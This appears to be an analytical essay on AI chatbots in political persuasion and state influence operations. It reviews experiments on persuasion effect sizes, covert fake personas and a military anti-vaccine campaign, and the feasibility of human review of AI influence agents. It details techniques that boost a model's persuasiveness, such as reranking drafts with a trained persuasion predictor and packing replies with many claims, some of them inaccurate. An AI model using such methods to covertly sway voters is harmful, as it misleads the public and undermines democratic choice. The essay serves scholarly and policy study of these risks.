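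AI is strongest in conversation, but campaigns have particular trouble reaching voters that way. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. A campaign would have to get those voters to spend six minutes with its chatbot. Simon and Altay cite research that found traditional campaign methods much easier to scale up than AI persuasion, because of the cost of getting people to take part.

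The exposure argument fails for anyone who already has an audience. Simon and Altay reported a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news, but *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026 millions were using chatbots to look up election information. These people start the conversation themselves, so a chatbot company that wanted to influence them would not have to pay for their attention. It would have the reach of a popular video and the persuasive power of a conversation. The exposure argument is therefore a reason to worry more about the owners of popular assistants and platforms than about campaigns that rent a model.

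### Rivals with the same tools

Two parties that rent the same chatbot may each gain about as many votes, leaving the margin unchanged. Critics of older research on campaigns similarly argued that campaigns seemed to have no effect because the two sides' advertising worked but cancelled out.

Kalla and Broockman reject the idea that opposing campaigns' efforts cancelled out in their experiments. The campaigns contacted voters chosen at random, and the opposing campaign did not know which voters these were, so it couldn't target its replies at them. If the contact had worked, the contacted voters would have differed from the rest. Cancellation therefore matters only if AI makes messages more effective than the old ones.

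The effects of AI campaigning cancel out only if both sides have similar reach and similar tools. Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, expects AI to help here, because a challenger who can't afford advertisements or paid staff will be able to compete with a rich incumbent. He also expects it to help foreign intelligence services, whose officers once needed to know the language of the country they targeted. The effects no longer cancel if a foreign state joins one side, if a party avoids AI because it fears a scandal, or if a ruling party keeps the best models for itself. Ballot measures may be especially exposed, since campaign contact clearly shifts votes there and one side may have nearly all the money.

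Timing can also upset the balance between rival campaigns. A campaign can answer an argument made well before the vote, but it has no time to answer a convincing fake released the night before.

Even if two parties' chatbots cancelled each other out exactly, neither party would have a reason to stop. A party that gave up its chatbot while its rival kept one would lose votes, so both would keep paying for no net gain. Nicholson foresaw much the same result if Britain and Russia both built railways to Seistan.

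### Trading against a false price

Voters who believe a false story usually lose nothing by it, and nobody pays a stranger to correct them. In a market, traders can profit from correcting one. When the forged takeover announcement lifted a share from $10.00 to $11.00, a trader who rang the company and learned that there was no bid could borrow shares, sell them at $11.00 and buy them back at $10.00 once the truth was out. Her selling would push the price down, and if hundreds of firms watched the share, many of them would be racing her to do it.

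A trader who moves a share price just by buying makes money only if others join in and buy from her near the top. If her purchases push the price from $10.00 to $10.50, she pays about $10.25 on average. Traders who see no news behind the rise sell to her. When she sells, the price falls again, and she gets an average of $10.25 at best, less fees.

This protection is weaker in smaller markets. In a thinly traded share, a trader might be able to sell only 200 shares before the price fell back. Her profit would be under $200, which may not cover the cost of checking the story and borrowing the shares. Some shares cannot be borrowed. Betting against a hoax is also risky. If the hoax spread and the price rose to $13.00, a trader who had sold borrowed shares at $11.00 would be losing $2.00 on each and might have to close her position before the price fell.

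A manipulator needs the false price to last only until she has sold. Other traders can shorten that time by trading against her, but this does not compensate the people who bought at $11.00. AI could help by checking rumours within seconds. But if many trading firms used similar models that made the same mistake, they would buy along with the manipulator.

The argument also assumes that the manipulator wants a profit. A government trying to cause panic in a rival's market could accept trading losses.

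## Three views of how states should respond

When a government finds a rival's fake personas among its voters, some officials would build the same tools. Others would protect the public at home and expose the operation without copying it. Some researchers think that building up these tools, and calling the build-up a race, may do more harm than the personas.

### The case for matching

The argument for matching has four steps.

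1. Rival states use AI to influence foreign publics, and will do more of it because it costs them little.
2. A government that only defends lets its rivals choose the audience, the subject and the moment.
3. People working by hand can't keep up with automated campaigns.
4. So the government should build AI that can influence foreign publics.

American officials make this case most openly. Shawn Chenoweth, Director of Cognitive Advantage at the US National Security Council, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The Country's First 'Cognitive Advantage' Chief* that nobody can control information the way an armoured brigade controls a road junction. He says a government can only take part, "preferably at a level that matters", or leave the outcome to others. According to DefenseScoop, General Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told senators there was "a void out there that's not being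 filled by our message" and that adversaries had filled it in Africa with falsehoods.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes technology that the same command wants to buy. The command wants AI agents that could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time" because, it writes, online information "moves too fast" for military staff. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

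These officials often describe the United States as behind. Sam Gray of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), wants new tools within three to five years for that reason. Chenoweth estimates that China spends more than $48 billion a year on influence, Russia about $2.6 billion and Iran about $1.8 billion, while the United States allocates perhaps $1.2 billion and may not spend it all. He gives no breakdown, so the Chinese figure may include activities unlike American influence operations. Influence also does not necessarily grow in proportion to spending.

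Other countries have similar plans. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' doctrine of online influence aims to "win the war before the war". India's Ministry of Defence announced plans in March 2026 for a Cognitive Warfare Action Force, an idea that CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, tentatively traces to a "war of narratives". Cognitive warfare means, roughly, operations aimed at how people think and decide, though Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to define it. Chinese military writers quoted in The Washington Times describe operations that "directly target human will, beliefs, thoughts and psychology". The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences gives the goal as "subduing the enemy without fighting", which is similar to the French aim. Officials in each country can therefore cite the other side's documents as a reason to build their own capabilities.

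The argument is weakest in explaining how matching protects anyone. If one state's personas mislead voters in a neighbouring state, the neighbour doesn't help those voters by misleading people in the first state. Matching could help where both states compete for the same foreign audience, as in Fenton's African example, because people there would hear from both sides, but the second state need not act covertly to achieve this.

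Matching could also deter a rival that fears retaliation, but only if the rival knows about the weapon and is vulnerable to it. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke writes that "the best defense is a good offense", yet he concedes that Chinese, Russian and Iranian censorship makes those countries hard to penetrate. (He is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and an executive at FilterLabs.AI.) An advocate of matching could answer that these governments censor so heavily because they fear what their citizens might hear, so even a weak capability might worry them.

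### The case for defence

People who favour defence argue that influence operations depend on hiding who is behind them, so exposing the source removes much of their power. They also argue that democracies are persuasive abroad largely because people believe them, and would lose that trust if they copied their rivals. The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* argues that the United States can't out-propagandise Beijing "without losing its soul". The Pentagon has run covert campaigns, however, so the article is too generous when it describes American messaging abroad as factual and openly branded.

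Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, and the political scientist Brett Benson study influence operations at Vanderbilt University. In *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, published in The Salt Lake Tribune, they describe documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that they say profiles individuals and deploys humanlike bots in line with Beijing's aims. GoLaxy denies having built a bot network or profiling tools aimed at individuals. Goldstein and Benson want researchers to map such operations, the FBI and the platforms to find false personas, companies to improve detection, and the Defense Department to target foreign influence networks. They don't ask the United States to build a system like GoLaxy's. Their last proposal would still take defence beyond the border, and shutting down another state's servers is an attack even though it spreads no propaganda.

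Some people who want offensive tools also support exposing hostile operations. Admiral Frank Bradley, who now leads Special Operations Command, calls "early credible illumination" of hostile behaviour "a critical advantage" in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The Cognitive Battlefield is Now Decisive Terrain* argues that credibly naming attackers makes attacking less worthwhile for them, and cites Latvia's criminal law against election deepfakes as an example of a firmer line. Exposure can also help an operator who only wants to spread distrust, but a government could limit this by publishing how few people saw the accounts along with the evidence of who ran them.

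Taiwan's experience shows why matching a rival's influence campaigns may not help the state under attack. According to War on the Rocks, Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded a steep rise during 2025 in false stories, bots and covert campaigns from China, meant to divide Taiwan's public and weaken its will to resist. Taiwan could not restore trust among its own citizens by dividing people in China.

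A report to the French Assemblée nationale, by contrast, treats influence abroad and protection against manipulation at home as two parts of one strategy. A supporter of defence alone would reply that the two interfere with each other. When a government accuses a rival of running fake accounts, the public has to take much of the evidence on trust, and people have less reason to believe a government that runs fake accounts itself.

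Defence also carries a danger at home, because officials who look for foreign personas have to read what citizens post and may mistake honest dissent for a foreign campaign. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which coordinated work against foreign disinformation, closed amid criticism that it interfered with domestic speech. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that other protective offices had gone too, that analysts now saw the subject as bad for their careers, and that "we are largely flying blind".

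Chenoweth thinks officials overuse the word "disinformation", since many hostile messages are opinions that their authors sincerely hold. He recalls counter-terrorism officials making unknown people famous by shutting down their accounts. Defenders can partly address his objection by judging accounts on their conduct, such as false identities and coordinated posting, rather than on their opinions. This gets harder as AI personas behave more like independent people.

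In markets, defence is a more natural response than matching a rival's manipulation. If a government's investors fall for a forged takeover announcement, it doesn't help them by forging one in the rival's market, where some of them may own shares. A company can deny a false takeover within hours, and an exchange can suspend trading until it does. There is no similarly quick way to counter a fake persona that has spent a year making friends with voters.

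### The case for restraint

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race to develop AI from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would promote cooperation.

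They were writing about AI in general, but the argument also fits influence, where a security dilemma could leave both publics more exposed than if neither government had started building. The French doctrine alarmed a rival in this way, at least in words, when Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, accused Paris of "the militarization of social networks", as Military Technology (2021) reported. Russia already had experience with online influence, so her complaint doesn't show that the doctrine changed Russian behaviour. But the French authors had themselves called the spread of the information fight into cyberspace "a generator of instability", according to Olejnik, in *French doctrine of information operations engaging over information space*. A critic quoted in Futurism objected on similar grounds to an American request for fake online identities, saying that it would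 "only embolden other militaries or adversaries to do the same".

More recent work examines who benefits from talk of an AI race. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2025 survey of the debate, quotes an argument that the story of a US–China race for AI dominance began as "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it. On this account, the actual race is mainly between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation.

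*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds that "only Washington" seems to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It warns that the United States could lose such a race, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or create an AI that escapes everyone's control.

Companies that sell influence tools also have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do. Much of what outsiders know about GoLaxy, for example, comes from the company's own documents. Chenoweth, who favours a much larger American effort, complains of "AI snake oil" salesmen who promise to model foreign audiences without having the data.

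The evidence about China's plans for superintelligence is a weaker guide to its plans for propaganda, because China might have no plan to win a race to superintelligence and still want better tools for influence. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes requests for deepfakes and for help with targeting information campaigns. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, report that the Chinese military aims to match or exceed American capabilities by mid-century. But Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles in the Chinese military's newspaper and found that their writers also worried about malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by adversaries.

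Advocates of matching have a serious objection to restraint. If one government gives up its swarm, its rival may keep using one and may see less risk in doing so. Advocates of restraint can reply that the government would give up only its own covert campaigns, which is a small loss if those campaigns barely work. It could still warn its voters and remove foreign accounts.

### Whether a democracy may influence foreigners in secret

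Democratic governments claim authority because their voters chose them. They have no such authority over foreign voters, and a government that secretly steers a foreign election interferes with the right it claims to defend, that of voters to choose their own government. The secrecy also keeps its own citizens from judging a policy carried out in their name.

Andrew Lohn, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers were misled about when a raid would come and from where. Most people accept such deception in war, but misleading civilians about their health or their politicians is much harder to defend.

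The Pentagon has acted on the case for matching rivals' influence campaigns. A 2024 Reuters investigation, recounted by The Intercept, found that the Defense Department had used fake online messages to discredit China's Covid vaccine in Asia. The messages called the vaccine "fake", although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. The general then in charge of special operations in the Pacific had urged Washington to "fight back" in the information space. The campaign could have put off a useful vaccine people who had no part in the dispute between the two governments.

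The best argument for covert influence is that the alternative may be worse. Chenoweth says he wants to give the president options besides "warheads on foreheads". A false rumour that keeps an armed group away from a village may save people whom an airstrike would kill. Secrecy can also be necessary, because people in a hostile country may dismiss a true report once they know a foreign government wrote it. Voters can authorise secret work through laws and elected overseers, as they already do for espionage. But covert influence, unlike most espionage, is meant to change foreign voters' minds.

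Yayboke says the United States need not "play fair" with foreign targets, but should never use AI content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians. That rule would have forbidden the vaccine campaign, but it would not forbid using false personas to favour one candidate in a peaceful election, which is the case that troubles supporters of democracy most.

*Convaincre pour vaincre* (2026), published by the French foreign policy institute Ifri, says that disinformation in the Sahel contributed directly to France's military withdrawal. It still holds that democracies must respond lawfully and truthfully, and that this difference from their rivals is not a weakness if they accept the tactical disadvantage. Under this standard, a government can broadcast, argue and translate as much as it likes, but under its own name.

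Covert campaigns can also fail to achieve their aims. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of false accounts, run by US Central Command, that had attracted little attention until then. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that such efforts "have not worked very well" and that AI tends to make them "stupider". When operators ask an AI about a country they barely understand, its answers may repeat what they already believe.

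### Keeping the tools from being used at home

France limits its military influence operations to targets outside its territory. American law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at Americans, and a Special Operations Command spokesman told The Intercept that the command's operations comply. Yayboke wants the same limit on AI agents. The limit is hard to maintain online, however, because a post written for readers in Manila can also reach readers in Chicago. False stories planted abroad could also end up in language models' training data, and so in the answers AI assistants give at home.

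A more direct danger is that the operators will target their critics. In its technology list, the command asks for a system that can access the profiles and networks of people trying to "counter or discredit our messages", and use what it learns to influence them. Journalists and researchers who expose a covert campaign would fit that description, and the passage makes no exception for Americans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin". A future leader could also use the same software to try to stay in office.

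Human review is the usual proposed safeguard, but its supporters disagree about how much review is possible. Yayboke wants people to have several points of control. Chenoweth says that anyone who expects to review every message in an AI-driven world is "out of [their] mind". Chenoweth would have staff set themes and let the AI steer conversations with foreigners.

Inspectors could instead check a sample of messages afterwards. If a system sends a million messages and 1,000 of them break the rules, an inspector who reads 3,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Sampling requires a complete log that the operators can't edit and an inspector who doesn't answer to them. It would not undo any harm, and it would not restrain a government that could dismiss the inspector.

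### Where the facts would decide

The size of the effect matters to all three positions. Chenoweth compares a small influence campaign to a bucket of water poured into the Potomac, which raises the river by an amount no instrument can detect. He concludes that campaigns need more scale or better measurement, but an undetectable effect may also be negligible. If opinion is evenly split, an experiment needs about 2.3 million people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.13 percentage points, the average that Kalla and Broockman found for late contact in American general elections. An effect of 3 points needs only about 4,400 in each group. A government with a powerful persuasion tool could therefore detect its effect with a fairly ordinary survey experiment, provided it could randomly choose who received the messages.

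It is harder to establish whether matching protects anyone. A state that built a swarm might then see fewer attacks because its rival was afraid or had lost interest, or because the attacks had become harder to find. Researchers would need to compare many states over several years, but the states that build such tools keep most details secret.

Restraint between rivals also depends on whether each can check that the other is keeping its word. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an AI swarm is software that can run on rented computers, using the same models that answer customers' emails. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) judges traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to separate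 military from civilian uses. An agreement on influence could instead ban particular conduct, such as running fake personas in another country's election. Observers would then look for the accounts and try to trace them to their operators. A state that chose matching would also need to trace accounts, because it can't deter an attacker it can't identify.

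## How far conversation with an AI moves voters

A state has little reason to match a rival's persuasive AI if that AI persuades hardly anyone. Researchers have mostly tested how well AI persuades by paying volunteers to talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, then comparing their ratings of a candidate or policy with those of a randomly chosen control group. Below, "points" are points on a 0 to 100 scale, and "percentage points" refer to the share of people who say or do something.

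### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around three national elections, with 2,306 participants in the United States in 2024, and 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland in 2025. It also reports an experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

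Each American participant chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and wrote a few sentences about it. A chatbot given these answers then argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. On a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended 2.9 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. This gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so it overstates what one party would gain on average if only it had a chatbot.

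The same gap was about 10 points in both Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts it reached 22.7 points among people without a strong view of the legalisation measure. A chatbot arguing for the measure also raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points compared with a control group, though that comparison included only 99 people. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern for ordinary campaigning, which barely moves votes in American general elections but does move them on ballot measures. Most Americans also knew a great deal about Harris and Trump already.

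Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, raised his party's share by 5.0 points. These figures are closer to a measure of actual votes than ratings are, but they are still survey answers.

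The American chatbots also made their own side's supporters more inclined to vote. Supporters who talked to a chatbot backing their candidate rated their likelihood of voting a little over 2 points higher than those who talked to the opposing chatbot. Among the minority who had not already said they were certain to vote, the difference was 4 to 5 points. The main Canadian comparisons showed no clear effect of this kind.

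According to Nature Asia (2025), a site of the journal's publisher, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But in the American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and disclosed its instructions only afterwards. People tend to resist persuasion they expect, so the American result may be a better guide to covert influence than to a campaign that openly offers voters a partisan chatbot.

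### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) ran much larger experiments to find out which features make a chatbot more persuasive. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The table shows how much various changes added to persuasion.

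| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 draft replies, openly released models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| Sending the best of several draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

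The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size. They differed in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. That difference increased persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote several drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A small state or a single party could do the same if it had tens of thousands of conversations with opinion ratings. Such data is hard to collect. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in this research, withholds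 transcripts of later experiments partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

Tailoring the arguments to each participant did surprisingly little. Some of the models were given a participant's age, party and own explanation of her views, but this never added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also found no clear loss when the chatbot could not personalise its arguments. These experiments give little support to Harari's fear that algorithms would steer people by knowing them better than they know themselves.

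Newer models still differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first experiment, a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees by 22.4 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for Grok 4. Telling a model to use facts no longer reliably made it more persuasive, and it cut GPT-4.1's average effect across two issues from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

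On the immigration question, each of these models moved opinion by about 20 percentage points, and the strongest and weakest were less than 4 points apart. If two campaigns rented different leading models and reached similar numbers of people, the campaign with the stronger model would gain only from the difference between the two models.

### Many claims, some of them false

Facts accounted for much of the persuasion in both 2025 studies. When Lin and colleagues told chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. The later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.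 Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (listening without judging and swapping personal stories), was less effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

The extra claims were less accurate. A model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. Telling the later version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the study.

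However, false information does not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers ordered one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that inaccuracy rose along with persuasive power, but that neither 2025 paper claims false information persuades better. Inaccuracy may have risen because a chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in ten minutes runs out of accurate ones.

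Listeners were poor at detecting the errors. In later experiments, which set AI against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners who can't tell which of a chatbot's claims are false are weighing a partly false case, even though the chatbot looks like a rational persuader because it offers facts.

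Inaccuracy may also favour one side. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two 2025 studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country Lin and colleagues studied. However, an AI model checked the claims, and its scores do not always separate errors from opinions. It gave 25 out of 100 for accuracy to a message saying Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, because she had dropped that position. But it gave 0 to a passage praising her honesty and respect for the law, much of which cannot be fact-checked.

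### Canvassers and champion debaters

The experiments that compared AI with people covered ten British policy questions, and listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows each group's effect relative to a neutral chat, and AI's lead over that group.

| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
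| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. The researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. The AI's lead was largest among listeners who disagreed at the start.

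Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

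Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the differences in effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. The speed limit changed length, delay and the number of claims at once, so this test can't separate their effects. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but the researchers couldn't tell whether each claim adds a little or whether more claims raise the chance that one suits the listener.

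A campaign might not be able to use this advantage. Many voters will not read 300 words at a time from a stranger. An AI that wrote shorter, slower messages would persuade no better than a good debater, though it could still talk to many more people at once. The experiment may also have handicapped the human persuaders, because they could not paste in prepared text, as a campaign volunteer can, and the canvassers had to work in writing.

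Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. A 30 to 60 second video in favour of the immigration policy raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers took that estimate from an earlier study because a technical fault had left their own video blank. The chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words to each participant, so the video may still have persuaded more people per minute of attention.

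Effects on policy opinions are a poor guide to votes. Coppock and colleagues found that an average campaign advertisement moved vote intention by only 0.7 percentage points, about one nineteenth of the video advertisement's effect on opinion about a single policy. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the contrast suggests that much of a chatbot's effect on policy opinions would not carry over to votes either.

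### How long the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British experiments of 2025 kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Lin and colleagues estimated that American participants kept about a third of the change in candidate preference after more than a month. This estimate was indirect, based on how much of each person's initial change remained. When they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, the remaining gap was about a quarter of its original size and could have been due to chance.

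The longest follow-up found much smaller effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had talked to debaters, canvassers or AI five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

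The lasting effect is at least evidence that participants had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect also fades, so if a campaign talks to voters in spring, most of it will be gone by an autumn election. If the campaign waits until the last weeks, most voters will already have settled on a party, according to Kalla and Broockman. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, which the researchers name as a question for future work. A company whose assistant people already use every week could repeat them more easily than a campaign could.

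### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations averaged seven minutes. The share who signed was higher than among people who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

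The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The second experiment, which compared eight ways of persuading, also found no clear link. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the AI mix all the methods.

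AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it gained signatures mainly by mobilising people who did. A party with many half-hearted supporters might therefore gain more by using AI to get them to vote than by using it to argue with opponents. It would also matter less that persuasion fades, because a reminder has to work only until the polls close. However, signing a petition online takes a minute, and the participants were already at a screen and being paid. Voting usually requires a trip, and the experiments did not test whether AI can get people to make it.

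Donations followed a similar pattern. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvasser conversations had a detectable effect on what they donated.

### Whether voters would take part

Outside an experiment, Vargiu and Nai point out, voters can ignore a chatbot, and they hear many competing messages.

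Voters may also dislike being approached by an AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge a description of a campaign seeking to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it used a person or a chatbot. In both countries, people found AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. Attempts to persuade drew similar disapproval, whether they came from a person or a chatbot.

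AI did worse in both countries on five measures, but willingness to take part in the conversation was not one of them. The penalty may therefore hurt a campaign's reputation more than it reduces the number of people who talk to its chatbot. It also depends on voters knowing that they are talking to an AI. A campaign that concealed its AI would avoid the penalty until someone exposed it, whereas a foreign state running false personas has no reputation with these voters to protect.

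Disclosing the use of AI may do little to protect people once they are in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### From conversations to votes

Suppose 5 million people vote and a candidate trails by 50,000 votes. To draw level, he needs 25,000 of his opponent's voters to switch, because each switch takes one vote from the opponent and gives it to him. Assuming each point of effect produces one switch per 100 conversations, an effect of 12.9 points would require 25,000 ÷ 0.129, or about 194,000 conversations. The table repeats this calculation for other effects from the experiments.

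| Effect used | Size | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a policy, straight after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 194,000 |
| Stated vote for Carney's party, straight after | 5.0 percentage points | 500,000 |
| Stated vote for Harris, straight after | 2.1 percentage points | 1.2 million |
| Opinion on a policy, five to ten months later | 1.9 points | 1.3 million |

The last estimate is especially uncertain. If the lasting effect were 0.4 points, the bottom of its interval, the candidate would need 6.3 million conversations, more than there are voters. At 3.3 points, he would need about 760,000. For comparison, if canvassing late in a general election gains one vote for every 800 people contacted, 25,000 switches would take 20 million contacts.

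The assumption that each point of average effect means one switch per 100 conversations is weakest for policy opinions. An average effect of 13 points could mean that 100 people all moved their rating of a policy from 30 to 43, and nobody changed sides, or that 13 people moved from 0 to 100 and the other 87 didn't move. The results with AI lie between these extremes. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But a voter who changes her mind about one policy can still vote as before, because she cares more about other issues or about the party.

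The stated votes avoid that problem, but people gave them within minutes of the conversation. The sums also treat every gain as a switch from the opponent, which narrows the gap by two votes. A supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home narrows it by only one, so winning by turnout alone would take 50,000 people.

Even the smallest total, 194,000 conversations, would take up about 45,000 hours of voters' time at 14 minutes each, the typical length in the experiments with debaters. About one voter in 26 would have to take part, and the campaign would have to find people who did not already support its candidate. If only one voter in 50 agreed to talk, the campaign would hold 100,000 conversations and gain at most 12,900 switches, about half of what it needs.

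The experiments' pay rates give a rough estimate of the cost per switch. Listeners earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. Leaving out the cost of running the AI, a switch would cost about £22 if the immediate effect of 12.9 points lasted until election day, and about £147 if only 1.9 points remained. All 25,000 switches would cost about £540,000 or £3.7 million, respectively. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, a rate the researchers set to attract experts. With their pay included, and at their immediate effect of 6.9 points, a switch would cost about £510. A real campaign would probably pay for advertisements, phone numbers and messages to people who never reply, rather than pay voters to listen, so its cost per switch could be much higher or lower.

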